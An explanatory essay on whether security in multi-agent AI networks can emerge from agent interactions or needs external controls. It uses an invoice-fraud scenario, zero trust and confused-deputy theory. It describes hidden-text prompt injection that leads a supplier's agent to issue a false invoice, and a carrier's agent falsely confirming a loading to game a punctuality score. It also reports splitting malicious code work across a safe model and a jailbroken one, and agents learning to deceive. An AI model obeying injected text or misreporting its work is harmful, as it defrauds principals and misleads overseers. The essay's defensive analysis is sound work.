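# Whether security can emerge from interactions among AI agents or must be supplied from outside

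## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and messages, with little human direction. Companies and private users are running more of these agents, and agents with different owners have begun to message one another, buy and sell, and pass on work. Securing these networks is an open problem, and researchers disagree about where the protection can come from. Some expect much of it to arise from interactions among the agents, as they warn each other, hold each other to norms, or spread a defence that one of them has found. Others think someone outside the network has to supply it by setting identities, permissions and checks that the agents cannot change.

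### A shipment with four owners

Suppose a retailer needs two thousand desk lamps. Its AI agent asks a lamp manufacturer's agent for a quote, and the two agree on a price and delivery date. The retailer's agent then books space on a lorry with a haulage company's agent. Once the lamps are loaded, the haulage company's agent confirms this, and an agent run by the retailer's bank pays the manufacturer's invoice. A different company runs each agent, and no employee reads the messages unless an agent stops to ask for approval.

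Now somebody sends the manufacturer a product sheet with a line of hidden text. The supplier's agent treats the line as an instruction and puts a stranger's account number on the invoice. The buyer's agent receives the invoice from the partner it has dealt with all morning and passes it on. The bank's agent finds that the amount matches the order and the carrier has confirmed the loading, so it pays. Things can also go wrong without an intruder. The carrier's agent may confirm a loading that is still an hour away, because its operator scores it on punctuality. Or the supplier's agent may get the buyer's agent to reveal, over a long negotiation, the most the retailer would pay.

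Each company has a firewall, a filter at the edge of its network that blocks forbidden traffic. The false invoice passes all of them because it arrives over an approved connection, from a real trading partner, in the right format. The hidden text did its damage at the manufacturer, whose systems the retailer's staff have no right to inspect. The bank can, and probably should, hold back payments to unfamiliar accounts, but that rule would protect only the payment step, not the retailer's price limit. A firewall around the whole transaction would need someone to run it, and none of the four companies has authority over the other three. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes the same point about agents of different organisations, such as a procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent.

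How much authority the companies still share depends on how they met. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind that summary, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may place their agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, as the retailer, the manufacturer, the haulier and the bank would if they all traded on one platform and accepted its terms. Or the agents may meet in the open with no governing body, as when the buyer's agent finds an unknown haulier on the web. A single shipment can mix these arrangements, and it may be least secure where no contract covers the interaction.

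### Why the question became practical

In 2025 this was still mostly a forecast. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare and often confined to tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses, and noted that developers tested their systems in isolation. By April 2026, agents of different users and organisations were in regular contact, according to Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), through assistants such as Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT and through older channels such as email and the code-sharing site GitHub. An early social network for agents only had drawn tens of thousands of them within days, then filled with spam and scams. Researchers could now observe agents interacting on such networks. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), which studies how agents on one of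 them respond to risky instructions from their peers, notes that earlier work on norms among artificial agents relied on simulation.

Business practice has moved more slowly. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. Companies kept their customer-facing agents on narrow tasks under strict limits, so the four-way shipment was somewhat ahead of what most firms were doing that summer. But consumers were less cautious, and their general-purpose agents were starting to appear as "users" of company services, so a firm can become part of a network of agents without deciding to build one.

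### Agents, principals and what there is to protect

The buyer's agent is an agent because it runs in a loop. As Reid and colleagues describe it, a language model plans a step, software around the model carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. A script that sends the same order form every Monday has no such loop, whereas the buyer's agent can read three quotes, find that none meets the date, and split the order.

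A **principal** is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The retailer is the principal of the buyer's agent. If the buyer's agent asks a helper agent to compare freight rates, the helper takes its orders from another agent. The retailer is at the top of the chain but may not know that the helper exists.

A **multi-agent network** consists of two or more agents that affect one another through messages or through a shared environment. A shared environment lets agents influence each other without exchanging messages. For example, if the carrier's agent marks Thursday as full in a public timetable, the buyer's agent changes its plan. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that the agents may hold private information and adapt to one another. They call security in such systems non-compositional, meaning that agents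 that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

We can judge whether a network is secure only after someone writes down a **threat model**, which is a description of what needs protection, who might attack it, and what the attacker can do. For the shipment, the things to protect might be the retailer's money and its price limit, and the attacker might be an outsider who can plant text in documents but cannot break encryption or enter the bank's computers. Having the buyer's agent check the account number with a person at the manufacturer helps against that outsider, but is worthless if the manufacturer itself is cheating. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether agents can protect themselves arises because authors have different attackers in mind.

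Security usually has three classic goals, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define in the standard way. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised parties can get at information. In the shipment, this applies most obviously to the retailer's price limit, which its own agent must know and the supplier's agent must not. *Integrity* means that nobody can alter or corrupt data without detection. An attacker who changed the account number on its way from one company to another would breach it, and a digital signature would expose the change. A signature helps less when the carrier's agent itself writes a false loading confirmation, or when hidden text misleads the supplier's agent into signing an invoice. For agents, integrity must also cover whether a message still reflects what the principal wanted. *Availability* means that legitimate users can reach the system when they need it. Someone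 who flooded the carrier's agent with requests for quotes could use up its computing budget and keep the lamps in the warehouse. The goals can also conflict. A bank's agent that froze every unusual payment would protect integrity but bring trade to a halt.

### Where external control ends and interaction begins

An **external control** is a rule, check or limit that someone outside the interaction sets and that the agents cannot change by interacting. **Interaction dynamics** are the ways agents' behaviour changes over time as they respond to one another. Real safeguards don't fit these definitions neatly, so it helps to ask separately who supplied the safeguard and whether the agents can alter it by interacting.

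A posting limit is clearly an external control. On the internal platform that Microsoft Research tested, which held more than a hundred agents, the operator made each agent wait 30 minutes between posts, and the agents could not shorten that delay by talking to one another. The benefit still appears in their interactions, where a false rumour has fewer chances to spread.

Voting is partly supplied from outside and partly emerges from the agents' interactions. The same platform let agents vote each other's posts up or down and restricted the tools of agents with low scores. The operator provided the ballot, counted the votes and imposed the penalty, while the agents judged who deserved a low score. If such a system protects anyone, both parts contribute to that protection, and an attacker can manipulate the votes without touching the operator's part. In the shipment example, a freight platform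 might suspend any haulier whose agent collects ten complaints. A rival with ten accounts could then use the rule to get a haulier suspended, even though no agent can repeal it.

A safety habit trained into a model causes the most confusion, because papers label it in opposite ways. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) calls training an *intrinsic* guardrail, since it shapes what a model is disposed to do, and reserves "external" for limits on what an agent is able to do. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counts training among the defences that remain external to the agent's reasoning while it works. Both accurately describe where training is located, but who supplies it matters more for the question of where protection comes from. Training comes from outside the interaction, even though it acts inside the agent. If the buyer's agent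 refuses an odd payment request because its developer trained it to, the developer supplied that protection before the four agents met.

A trained habit may be less firm than a posting limit, because the agent's behaviour depends on what the other agents write, even if the model's weights stay fixed during the negotiation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers got past twelve recent defences against manipulated prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time. A trained refusal is supplied from outside but is still open to pressure from inside the interaction, so it is not an external control in the full sense.

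A warning from one agent to another is the simplest form of interaction. The carrier's agent notices that the manufacturer's account number differs from last month's and tells the buyer's agent, which then withholds the payment. Nobody outside arranged this. If the carrier had ordered its agent to report every changed account number, the order would come from outside, but the response of the buyer's agent would still be interaction. The buyer's agent is free to ignore the warning, and a dishonest carrier's agent can send a false one to delay a competitor.

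### Three claims and what would test them

The **strong claim** is that interaction among agents can secure a network with nothing supplied from outside for that purpose. Every model has had some training, so the claim has to allow general ability gained that way, but it excludes protective training, protective rules and identity checks. Commercial models already have safety training when they reach users, so experiments with them seldom test the strong claim cleanly.

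Few researchers defend it in that form. Shen and colleagues use language that comes close. They contrast a "castle", which relies on walls, with a "cell", which carries its own defences, and they argue that a gateway cannot distinguish a harmless tool call from a malicious one when both take the same route. In their design, agents generate "vaccines" against attacks and pass them to their peers. But the lowest layer of that design is a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that proves an agent's identity, because without it agents could not distinguish real vaccines from forged ones. Shen and colleagues report no large-scale experiments. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hephaestus*, also want protection to come from the collective behaviour of a population of defensive agents, but they too describe that population as bounded and governed. *Hephaestus* is a research agenda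 and reports no tests.

It would be good evidence for the strong claim if attacks died out in a network without protective rules, identities or training, but succeeded against the same agents when they could not communicate. The result would also have to hold against an attacker who knows how the agents warn one another and plans around it. One failed network would not refute the claim, which is only that interaction *can* produce security. A proof that some attack always succeeds unless an outsider supplies a particular condition would count heavily against the claim. So would a series of experiments in which protection disappears whenever the experimenters remove that condition.

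The **conditional claim** is that interactions among agents can provide security once someone supplies certain conditions, such as reliable identities. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) falls under this claim. It proposes shared norms about which agent may speak and on what, contracts that settle matters such as who may authorise a postponement, and a personal firewall for each agent that blocks invalid messages. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) also argues for layers of protection, modelled on how societies combine immunity, norms and law.

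To support the conditional claim, an experiment has to show that agents do better when they have the conditions and can act on each other's conduct than when they have the conditions alone. The details of what the outsider supplies can also matter a great deal, as *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) shows. In its simulations, competing agents, half of them misbehaving, could report one another for breaking rules. When a single report was enough to remove an agent, misbehaving agents filed false reports against competitors, and in two of three settings the well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as the others. A better mechanism, which also relied on agents' reports, tracked how reliable each agent had been over time and punished repeated false reports more and more heavily. It wrongly removed half as many well-behaved agents while being equally effective against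 misbehaving ones.

The **external claim** is that dependable protection comes only from external controls. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes pairing every agent with a separate program that allows, edits or blocks each message and can refer a case to the user. For the bank's agent, such a program could refuse any account number missing from the signed contract, however persuasive the invoice. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) gives a reason to prefer blocking to punishment: "a price that is always charged can still be paid". An agent that stands to gain enough from a violation can accept the penalty, whereas blocking removes the option.

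In the most direct test so far, Hyland-Wood and colleagues placed ten agents from three organisations in a simulated town where agents could steal, punch or set fires. Crime stayed at zero when an honest central host refused such actions. When the researchers scripted the host to cheat for its own organisation, that organisation's agents committed 71 crimes over five runs, none of 42 complaints succeeded, and all 55 of the host's false accusations did. The agents kept filing complaints, but none proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation, although they could have. In a third arrangement, an action took effect only if the other organisations' computers each checked and accepted it. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions.

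This evidence supports the external claim, but it has limits. All the agents ran on one model, a single agent with a quarrelsome profile committed all 71 crimes, the agents had no means of attacking the checking system, and that system was designed for the same study that tested it. Its rules could block a forbidden action but could not judge whether a permitted message misled its reader. In the shipment example, they would stop a payment to an unlisted account but let through a convincing false assurance about the delivery date. Evidence against the external claim would have to come from harms of the second kind, in cases where agents, by questioning and warning each other, reliably catch a deception that every fixed check has passed. The cheating host also complicates the meaning of "outside". It had authority over the agents, and they could not change its rules, but it belonged to one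 of the parties, so its control protected the other two only as far as its owner was honest.

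## How the security of a network differs from the security of its agents

Testing an agent before connecting it to others may reveal little about the network, because agents that are safe separately can do harm together. The main argument for protection through interaction starts from the same observation and reasons that if interactions among individually harmless agents can create danger, they may also create safety.

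### What emergence means

Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that a system of interacting parts shows but none of its parts shows individually. One of their examples is a termite colony, which builds a mound although a single termite may be unable to. By this definition, a property of a network is emergent only if the network has it, no single agent has it, and it depends on how the agents interact.

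The last condition rules out mere totals. If ten agents each send a hundred messages an hour, the thousand they send together is only a total. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount a small experiment whose result is closer to a total than to emergence. A language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and the researchers tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This loss is large, but it resembles a total because a single rewrite already loses facts and further rewrites add to the loss.

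People also use "emergent" for anything that surprises them, but surprise depends on what the observer knows. An agent working alone can surprise its developer with its answer to an odd request, even though nothing has emerged from any interaction. Emergent properties can also be predictable. If a safe opens only when two keyholders are present, their ability to open it is emergent, yet the bank that bought the safe predicted it. Hammond and colleagues write that emergent properties are by definition hard to predict from the individual components. That is true for someone who knows only the components, but someone who also knows how they fit together may find the prediction easy.

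Emergence can be useful or harmful. The computer scientist John Rushby remarks in a set of slides that engineers build systems to get behaviour found in no component, and he lists unwanted emergent behaviour as the accompanying difficulty (Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*). When security is non-compositional, safe agents can form an unsafe network, and insecurity is the emergent property.

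Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have set out a research field around this problem, which they call **multi-agent security**. Its first workshop was in 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They define the field as the study of threats that arise or grow through interaction between agents, the defences against them, and how much those defences reduce performance and coordination. It also covers the design of secure protocols and environments, and the points where agents deal with people and institutions. These threats can arise without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite experiments in which agents playing hidden-role games learned to manipulate and betray their teammates although nobody had trained them to deceive. They also argue that non-compositionality limits what an observer can detect, since agents can hide their coordination in messages that look ordinary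 even to someone who reads all of them.

### Two safe agents and one leak

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal model of how safe agents combine into an unsafe system. The model starts with a finite set of capabilities, which are things a system can do, such as searching a database. A rule is a pair (S, T) of sets of capabilities with no member in common. Once all the capabilities in S are present, all those in T become available. The capabilities and rules form a directed hypergraph. In an ordinary directed graph, each arrow runs from one point to one point, but in a hypergraph an arrow can start from several points at once, so a rule can require several capabilities together.

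An agent starts with a set of capabilities A, and rules determine which new capabilities it can gain from those it already has. The *closure* of A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and to which no rule can add anything. It can be computed by starting with A and applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new, so it contains everything the agent can eventually do. A is safe if cl(A) contains no capability that someone has marked as forbidden.

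Spera's theorem is that two sets can each be safe even though their union, which contains everything in either set, is not.

The smallest such case needs only three capabilities and one rule. Let *r* be the ability to read customer records, *m* the ability to send mail outside the company, and *f* the forbidden outcome, customer records leaving the company. The only rule is that *r* and *m* together produce *f*. A support agent has only *r*, and a newsletter agent has only *m*. The rule doesn't apply to either capability alone, so cl({r}) = {r} and cl({m}) = {m}, and each agent is safe on its own. Together the agents have both capabilities, so the rule applies and cl({r, m}) = {r, m, f}.

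Two agents in an office might together leak customer information to an outsider. The newsletter agent asks the support agent which customers complained last month. The support agent answers, since the question is reasonable coming from a colleague, and the newsletter agent includes the answer in an email to the contractor who writes the newsletter. An auditor who examined each agent separately would have approved both.

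Two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule requires more than one condition to be met. If every rule had only one condition and the two agents together could reach an unsafe capability *f*, we could trace the steps back from *f* to a single capability that one of the agents held at the start. That agent could have reached *f* alone, so it was never safe, and an audit of individual agents would be enough.

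Rules with several conditions seem to be common. Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one such dependency in 42.6% of them. The sequences came from ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how often capabilities combine, not how often the result is harmful. An automated method identified many of the dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it may have miscounted them systematically.

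In an experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, an attacker who wanted code with a security hole had access to two models, both since superseded. Claude 3 Opus was capable enough but refused malicious requests, while a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards bypassed complied but was less capable. The attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone, but 43% of the time when splitting the work between them.

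Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. The theorem matters in practice because it shows that approving agents one at a time does not guarantee that the network they form is safe. Spera also gives a test for groups of any size. A group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a *minimally unsafe* set, which is an unsafe set, such as {r, m}, that becomes safe when any one capability is removed.

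A company that owns all the agents could run this test before connecting them. Nobody could run it for the lamp shipment, because the retailer does not know which tools the haulier's agent has, and the haulier has little reason to disclose them. The theorem therefore does not prove that external controls suffice. Whoever imposes them needs to know the capabilities and rules of the whole network. A filter that examines one agent at a time would pass both the support agent and the newsletter agent, as the auditor did.

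The theorem also does not rule out protection through interaction. In Spera's model, capabilities only accumulate, and adding an agent can never take an ability away from the group. The model therefore cannot represent a newsletter agent that becomes suspicious and refuses to forward the records. Because it excludes such protective behaviour from the start, its results are not evidence against that behaviour. The model also pools everything two combined agents can do, regardless of what they say to each other or whether they would cooperate. That assumption is right for a defender preparing for the worst case. As Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note, security analysts usually treat all compromised machines as if one powerful attacker controlled them. But the assumption exaggerates the danger when two honest agents rarely exchange messages.

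### What computer security already knew about joining systems

Researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they were designing military computers that held both secret and unclassified data. A common requirement was *noninterference*, which meant that the actions of users with access to secrets must not affect what users without access could see. Daryl McCullough found that systems could each meet a requirement of this kind but violate it once connected, a problem he discusses in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

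A textbook device shows how this can happen. It has two secret inputs, the bits *x* and *y*. It draws a random bit *r*, sends *r* out on a secret line, and then publishes x ⊕ y ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Since *r* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, anyone who sees only the published bit learns nothing about *x* or *y*. Connecting the secret output to the second secret input only moves secret data between secret lines, which no policy forbids. But *y* now equals *r*, so the device publishes x ⊕ r ⊕ r. The two copies of *r* cancel, which reveals the secret bit *x*.

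The problem comes from feedback, where a system's output returns to it as input. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are joined without feedback. It also gave a method of joining systems with feedback that preserves noninterference. Agents that negotiate are in a feedback loop, since each reply shapes the next question.

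McCullough's own remedy was a property called *restrictiveness*, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. McCullough (1990) explains in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that restrictive systems hooked together always form another restrictive system. In *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, Mantel (2002) lists further properties that survive any composition, and others that survive only if designers limit how the parts connect. Whether security composes therefore depends on how it is defined, and engineers don't always use definitions that compose. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that a condition enforced by several practical code-checking tools can fail when two programs that satisfy it run side by side.

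In 2001 the cryptographer Ran Canetti introduced *universal composability*, which compares a real protocol with an imaginary one where a perfectly trustworthy party does the job. The protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, some attack on the imaginary version would look the same to everything around it, including other protocols running at the same time. Designers can then use the protocol inside any larger system as if the trustworthy party were there. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two parties cannot meet this standard only by exchanging messages, even for a digital sealed envelope, which fixes a choice now and reveals it later. They can meet it if someone outside provides a suitable starting point, such as a random string that neither party chose.

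It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI agents, because they assume that someone can specify each component's possible behaviour exactly. Almost any part of a secret that a language model has read can influence the wording of its public messages, so it is hard to see how a developer would prove the model restrictive. The older theory may instead be useful for the software around the model, which controls where messages can go.

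### From emergent insecurity to emergent security

The argument for emergent protection begins with the premise that a network can be insecure even if each of its agents is safe, which Spera's theorem and the device with the random bit establish. It then adds that interaction causes the insecurity, because the same agents would do no harm if kept apart. This also seems right, and it makes the insecurity emergent.

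The next premise is the doubtful one. It holds that if interaction can turn safe parts into an unsafe whole, it can also turn unsafe parts into a safe whole. The second claim does not follow from the first. Two harmless chemicals may combine into a poison, but this does not show that two dangerous ones can combine into something harmless. That needs its own example, such as sodium and chlorine combining into table salt. In Spera's model no such example exists, because an unsafe set stays unsafe whatever one adds to it.

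Engineers can protect a system by combining parts that are each unreliable. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes the *self-checking pair*, which is common in equipment whose failure could kill people. Two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker compares the results. If they differ, the pair shuts down and a higher-level system takes over. A processor with a hardware fault cannot be relied on to detect its own errors, but the pair usually catches them.

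Stopping an attack can require contributions from more than one agent, just as the leak of customer records did. When the carrier's agent warns the buyer's agent about a changed account number, stopping the fraud requires both the first agent's knowledge and the second agent's power to withhold payment.

Mantel gives the closest formal counterpart, a proof that certain security properties emerge when components are joined, even though nobody has verified those properties for the components. This means that, under Mantel's conditions, designers can connect an untrusted, possibly malicious program to the secret side of a system without inspecting it, as long as the program cannot itself take part in any event that outsiders see. The secrecy of the whole system then depends on how its parts are connected, not on the program's honesty.

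So security can emerge from interaction, as the argument concludes, although the argument does not prove it. But in each engineering example, someone outside the interaction supplied something important: an engineer built the checker, and a designer decided which events the untrusted program could take part in. Rushby describes the same pattern in aircraft. He writes that most kinds of safety emerge from the interactions of many components. Designers first use *partitioning*, which separates programs that share a computer so that they can affect each other only along approved routes, and then work on making the approved interactions correct. These cases support the conditional claim, but for the strong claim they show only that emergent protection is not a contradiction.

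Calling all security emergent, as some security experts would, doesn't settle where protection comes from. Neumann (2009), in *Inherently Secure Code?*, a message to a mailing list for programmers, calls security an emergent property of the entire system or enterprise and describes talk of a secure component as "rather fatuous". If he is right, every secure system has emergent security, including one protected entirely by a firewall and a strict administrator. The word then doesn't distinguish protection that agents produce from protection that an operator installs.

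### Typical behaviour and the attacker who looks for exceptions

The most serious objection to emergent protection is that emergent regularities only usually hold, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. Termites build sound mounds on average, but nobody is searching for the one arrangement of soil that would make a mound collapse. Rushby similarly distinguishes properties we want "most of the time" from those we want "all the time". We can tolerate a laptop that occasionally freezes, but not one that catches fire. He observes that engineers can predict the first kind of property from the components quite well, but are much less good at predicting the second, usually because the components interact unexpectedly. For this reason the American aviation regulator certifies only whole aircraft and engines.

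A defense that works well enough against honest mistakes can still fail against an attacker. Suppose that agents stop 99 of every 100 false invoices by warning each other. If the false invoices are honest mistakes, the network pays one in a hundred of them, which most businesses could tolerate. But an attacker can send 200 different forgeries for almost nothing. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If one does, the attacker knows which version worked and can send it again.

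The self-checking pair has the same weakness. Rushby used automated analysis to find when the pair would deliver a wrong result. In one case, both processors fail and produce the same wrong answer, which engineers can dismiss as extremely improbable when the faults are random. In another, both processors work properly but receive the same wrong input. An attacker can cause either case deliberately. Two agents that check each other's work may both read the same forged product sheet, and if they run on the same model, they may well misread it in the same way.

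Defenders of emergent protection can reply that external controls fail in exceptional cases too. Rushby says that monitors and similar safeguards only reduce how often failures happen or how bad they are. The designers of military systems spent decades trying to stop secret programs from signalling to unclassified ones through side effects, such as changes in a processor's speed. In ordinary operating systems, they could consistently limit the leak only to about one bit per second. That rate would hardly matter for a satellite photograph, but it would leak a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes. The central host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town was an external control that failed completely once its owner cheated. On this view, the two kinds of protection differ in degree: how often each fails, what resources an attacker needs to make it fail, and how much damage follows.

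The reply is sound, and the objection also goes too far if it is aimed at emergence itself. Mantel's emergent properties hold for every possible run of the system, not just typical ones. The objection applies to any protection observed only on average, including a spam filter that an operator installs. It may not apply to a proof about how agents interact.

But the differences of degree can be large, and they probably favour external controls at present. A fixed control, such as a rule that the bank pays only accounts named in the signed contract, can fail in ways that people can list in advance, such as a stolen signing key or a bug in the code that checks the contract. Defenders can work through such a list. When agents protect a network by warning each other, their behaviour shifts as they respond to new messages, some of which the attacker may have written. A measurement made before the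 attacker tried to influence the network may no longer apply. Evidence for emergent protection therefore has to come from tests in which the attacker knows about the defence and adapts to it.

The two kinds of protection can also work together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think groups of agents might be made more robust than single agents if the members can compensate for each other's faults. For threats that monitoring may never detect, they suggest limiting permissions, resources and shared state to bound the worst possible harm. Suppose the retailer's bank lets no more than £1,000 a day go to unfamiliar accounts. An attacker who finds the one forgery in a hundred that works can then take only £1,000 a day that way until somebody notices. The agents' warnings would still be useful, even if they sometimes fail, because the limit doesn't make the theft less likely or alert anyone to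 it.

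## Perimeters, zero trust and permissions carried by messages

The £1,000 limit works without a boundary around the four companies. The bank applies it to its own payments, and it holds even if an attacker has already misled one of the bank's agents. This matters because Shen and colleagues' contrast between castle and cell invites the argument that protection from outside depends on a **perimeter**, a fixed boundary that separates trusted insiders from untrusted outsiders, with checks at the crossing points. On this argument, no perimeter can enclose agents that belong to different companies and meet on the open web, so their protection has to come from their interactions.

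The argument is right that nobody can enclose such agents. But a perimeter is only one kind of external control, and a network without one can still use the others. Companies learned this long before AI agents, when their own perimeters stopped working.

### How ordinary computing gave up the perimeter

A company in the 1990s could keep its computers on an office network behind a firewall and let anyone on that network reach most internal systems. By the early 2000s, employees were connecting from home, suppliers needed access to ordering systems, and worms got in through email and web traffic that the firewall had to allow. Jon Measham named this trend **de-perimeterisation** in a 2001 paper. In January 2004, a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum to work out what should replace the boundary. They wanted to protect systems and data at several levels, using encryption,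 secure protocols and checks attached to the data.

Google made the change on a large scale after Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign of 2009. Its new design, **BeyondCorp**, treats the office network as no safer than the public internet, so an employee at Google's headquarters goes through the same checks as one in a café. One component estimates how far to trust a laptop, using evidence such as whether it has the right software installed. Another compares that estimate with the access policy for the application the employee wants to open. Laptops that Google does not manage get no access.

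In 2010 the analyst John Kindervag used the name **zero trust** for stricter designs of this kind, and in 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general zero trust architecture. A zero trust system checks every request and grants none merely because it comes from inside a network. Its designers assume that an attacker may already be inside.

When the network perimeter failed, engineers moved external controls closer to the things they wanted to protect, rather than relying on how laptops interacted. So the lack of a perimeter doesn't imply that protection must come from interaction. Nor does this history prove that the same controls will be enough for AI agents, which, unlike laptops, can be persuaded to do things.

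### One payment under zero trust

Suppose the bank has adopted zero trust, and its agent tries to pay the manufacturer £18,000 for the lamps. The agent cannot contact the payment system directly, so its request goes to an *enforcement point*, a gateway that forwards the request only if a separate *decision point* approves it. CyberDefenders' *What Is Zero Trust Architecture?* describes this arrangement for an employee opening an application. It also applies to agents because, as SecurityWeek notes, NIST's model does not distinguish between requests from people and requests from processes.

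The decision point first checks the agent's identity. The agent signs its request with a secret key that the bank issued, so a stranger cannot pose as the bank's agent.

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists the health of the requesting device among the things to check, along with the requester's role and location, the sensitivity of the resource, and whether the behaviour fits earlier behaviour. For a laptop, "health" might mean recent security updates. For the bank's agent, it would have to cover which model the agent runs on, which tools it has, and whether anyone has changed its standing instructions. The agent's health is harder to check than a laptop's, because a document the agent read a minute ago may have changed what it will do next without changing any of those things.

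The decision point then applies the bank's policy, which might allow this agent to make supplier payments of up to £20,000, but only to accounts named in a signed contract. The genuine invoice would meet both conditions, but the false one would fail, however convincing it looks, because the stranger's account is not in the contract.

If the answer is yes, the gateway opens a protected session for this payment only, so the agent keeps no access that it could use for the next invoice. The bank also records the request and the decision. NETSCOUT's *Interpreting NIST SP 800-207* explains that such logs are used in later decisions. For example, if the agent makes ten requests in one morning to pay unfamiliar accounts, the bank might refuse the eleventh and call the retailer.

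The bank has now replaced one firewall with a key issuer, a check on the agent's state, a policy, a gateway and a log, all of which are external controls. The name "zero trust" is therefore a little misleading. The bank no longer trusts a request because of where it comes from, but it has to trust the key issuer and whoever writes the policy. The bank's authority also stops at its own systems, and controls that span several organisations raise other difficulties.

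Much depends on the policy's terms. If the bank had written only that its agent may pay the retailer's suppliers, the false invoice would have been paid, because the request would have come from the right agent, working properly and making a routine kind of request.

### The right agent with the wrong request

Computer security specialists have known about this kind of failure since the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, in a system directory. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for optional debugging output, and one user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was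 in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

A **confused deputy** is a program that misuses its legitimate authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. In one case, a compiler used a permission it had been given for keeping statistics to serve somebody else's request. Checking the compiler's identity would not have helped, because it really was the compiler.

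The lamp shipment involves at least two confused deputies. The supplier's agent is authorized to issue invoices in the manufacturer's name, and hidden text in a product sheet leads it to issue a false one. The buyer's agent is authorized to submit invoices for payment and submits the false one. The attacker never impersonates anyone, so the signature on every message is genuine.

AI agents are probably easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. The user at Tymshare had to enter the billing file's name in the one place where the compiler accepted a file name, whereas an agent may treat almost any text it reads as an instruction. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security-tool vendor Semgrep, predicts that a web full of agents will produce confusable deputies "at superhuman rates".

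*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which designs zero trust for agents on supercomputers, notes that existing zero trust systems concentrate on who is asking for access and in what context. Those checks are necessary, but a correctly authenticated agent can still go beyond its task after hostile text has hijacked it. In the bank's case, better identity checks would not have caught the false invoice, but the rule about accounts in the contract did because it tested the payment itself, not the agent requesting it.

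### Permissions that travel with the request

The episode convinced Hardy that computers needed *capabilities*. He used the word more narrowly than Spera's model, where it covered anything a system can do. Hardy's capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and lets its holder use it, much as a car key fits one car and starts it. In an **object-capability** system, programs can affect each other only by sending messages, and they can send messages only to things they hold references to. Messages can carry references, so a program can pass a permission to another program along with the request that needs it.

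At Tymshare, the user would have handed the compiler a permission to write to a particular file instead of typing the file's name. The user had no permission for the billing file, so could not have handed one over. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of teaching slides, gives a modern version in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, which has no general authority over the directory to misuse.

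The retailer could protect its money in a similar way. It would give the buyer's agent permission to make one transfer of up to £18,000 from the retailer's account to the account named in the contract. The buyer's agent would send this permission to the bank's agent with the invoice, and the bank's agent would have no other power over the retailer's money. A false invoice would then come without permission to pay the account it named.

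The holder of a permission can also pass on a weaker one. If the retailer wanted to be able to cancel a permission, it could give access to a small program that forwards payment requests until the retailer switches it off. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a related proposal, *agent delegation tokens*, which add cryptographic records to existing identity systems so that one agent can delegate limited actions to another.

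Object capabilities come closer than zero trust does to security through interaction. Agents pass permissions to one another as they interact, and an agent cannot pass on a permission it does not hold. No central decision point has to rule on each request. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, approached access control as part of the wider problem that separately written programs, combined so they can cooperate, "may instead destructively interfere in unanticipated ways".

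But the agents cannot create this protection among themselves. An operating system, a programming language or a cryptographic scheme has to make the references unforgeable, and the principals have to decide who holds which permissions at the start. The design therefore supports the conditional claim. It does not solve Spera's problem, since permissions that are each harmless can still combine into a leak.

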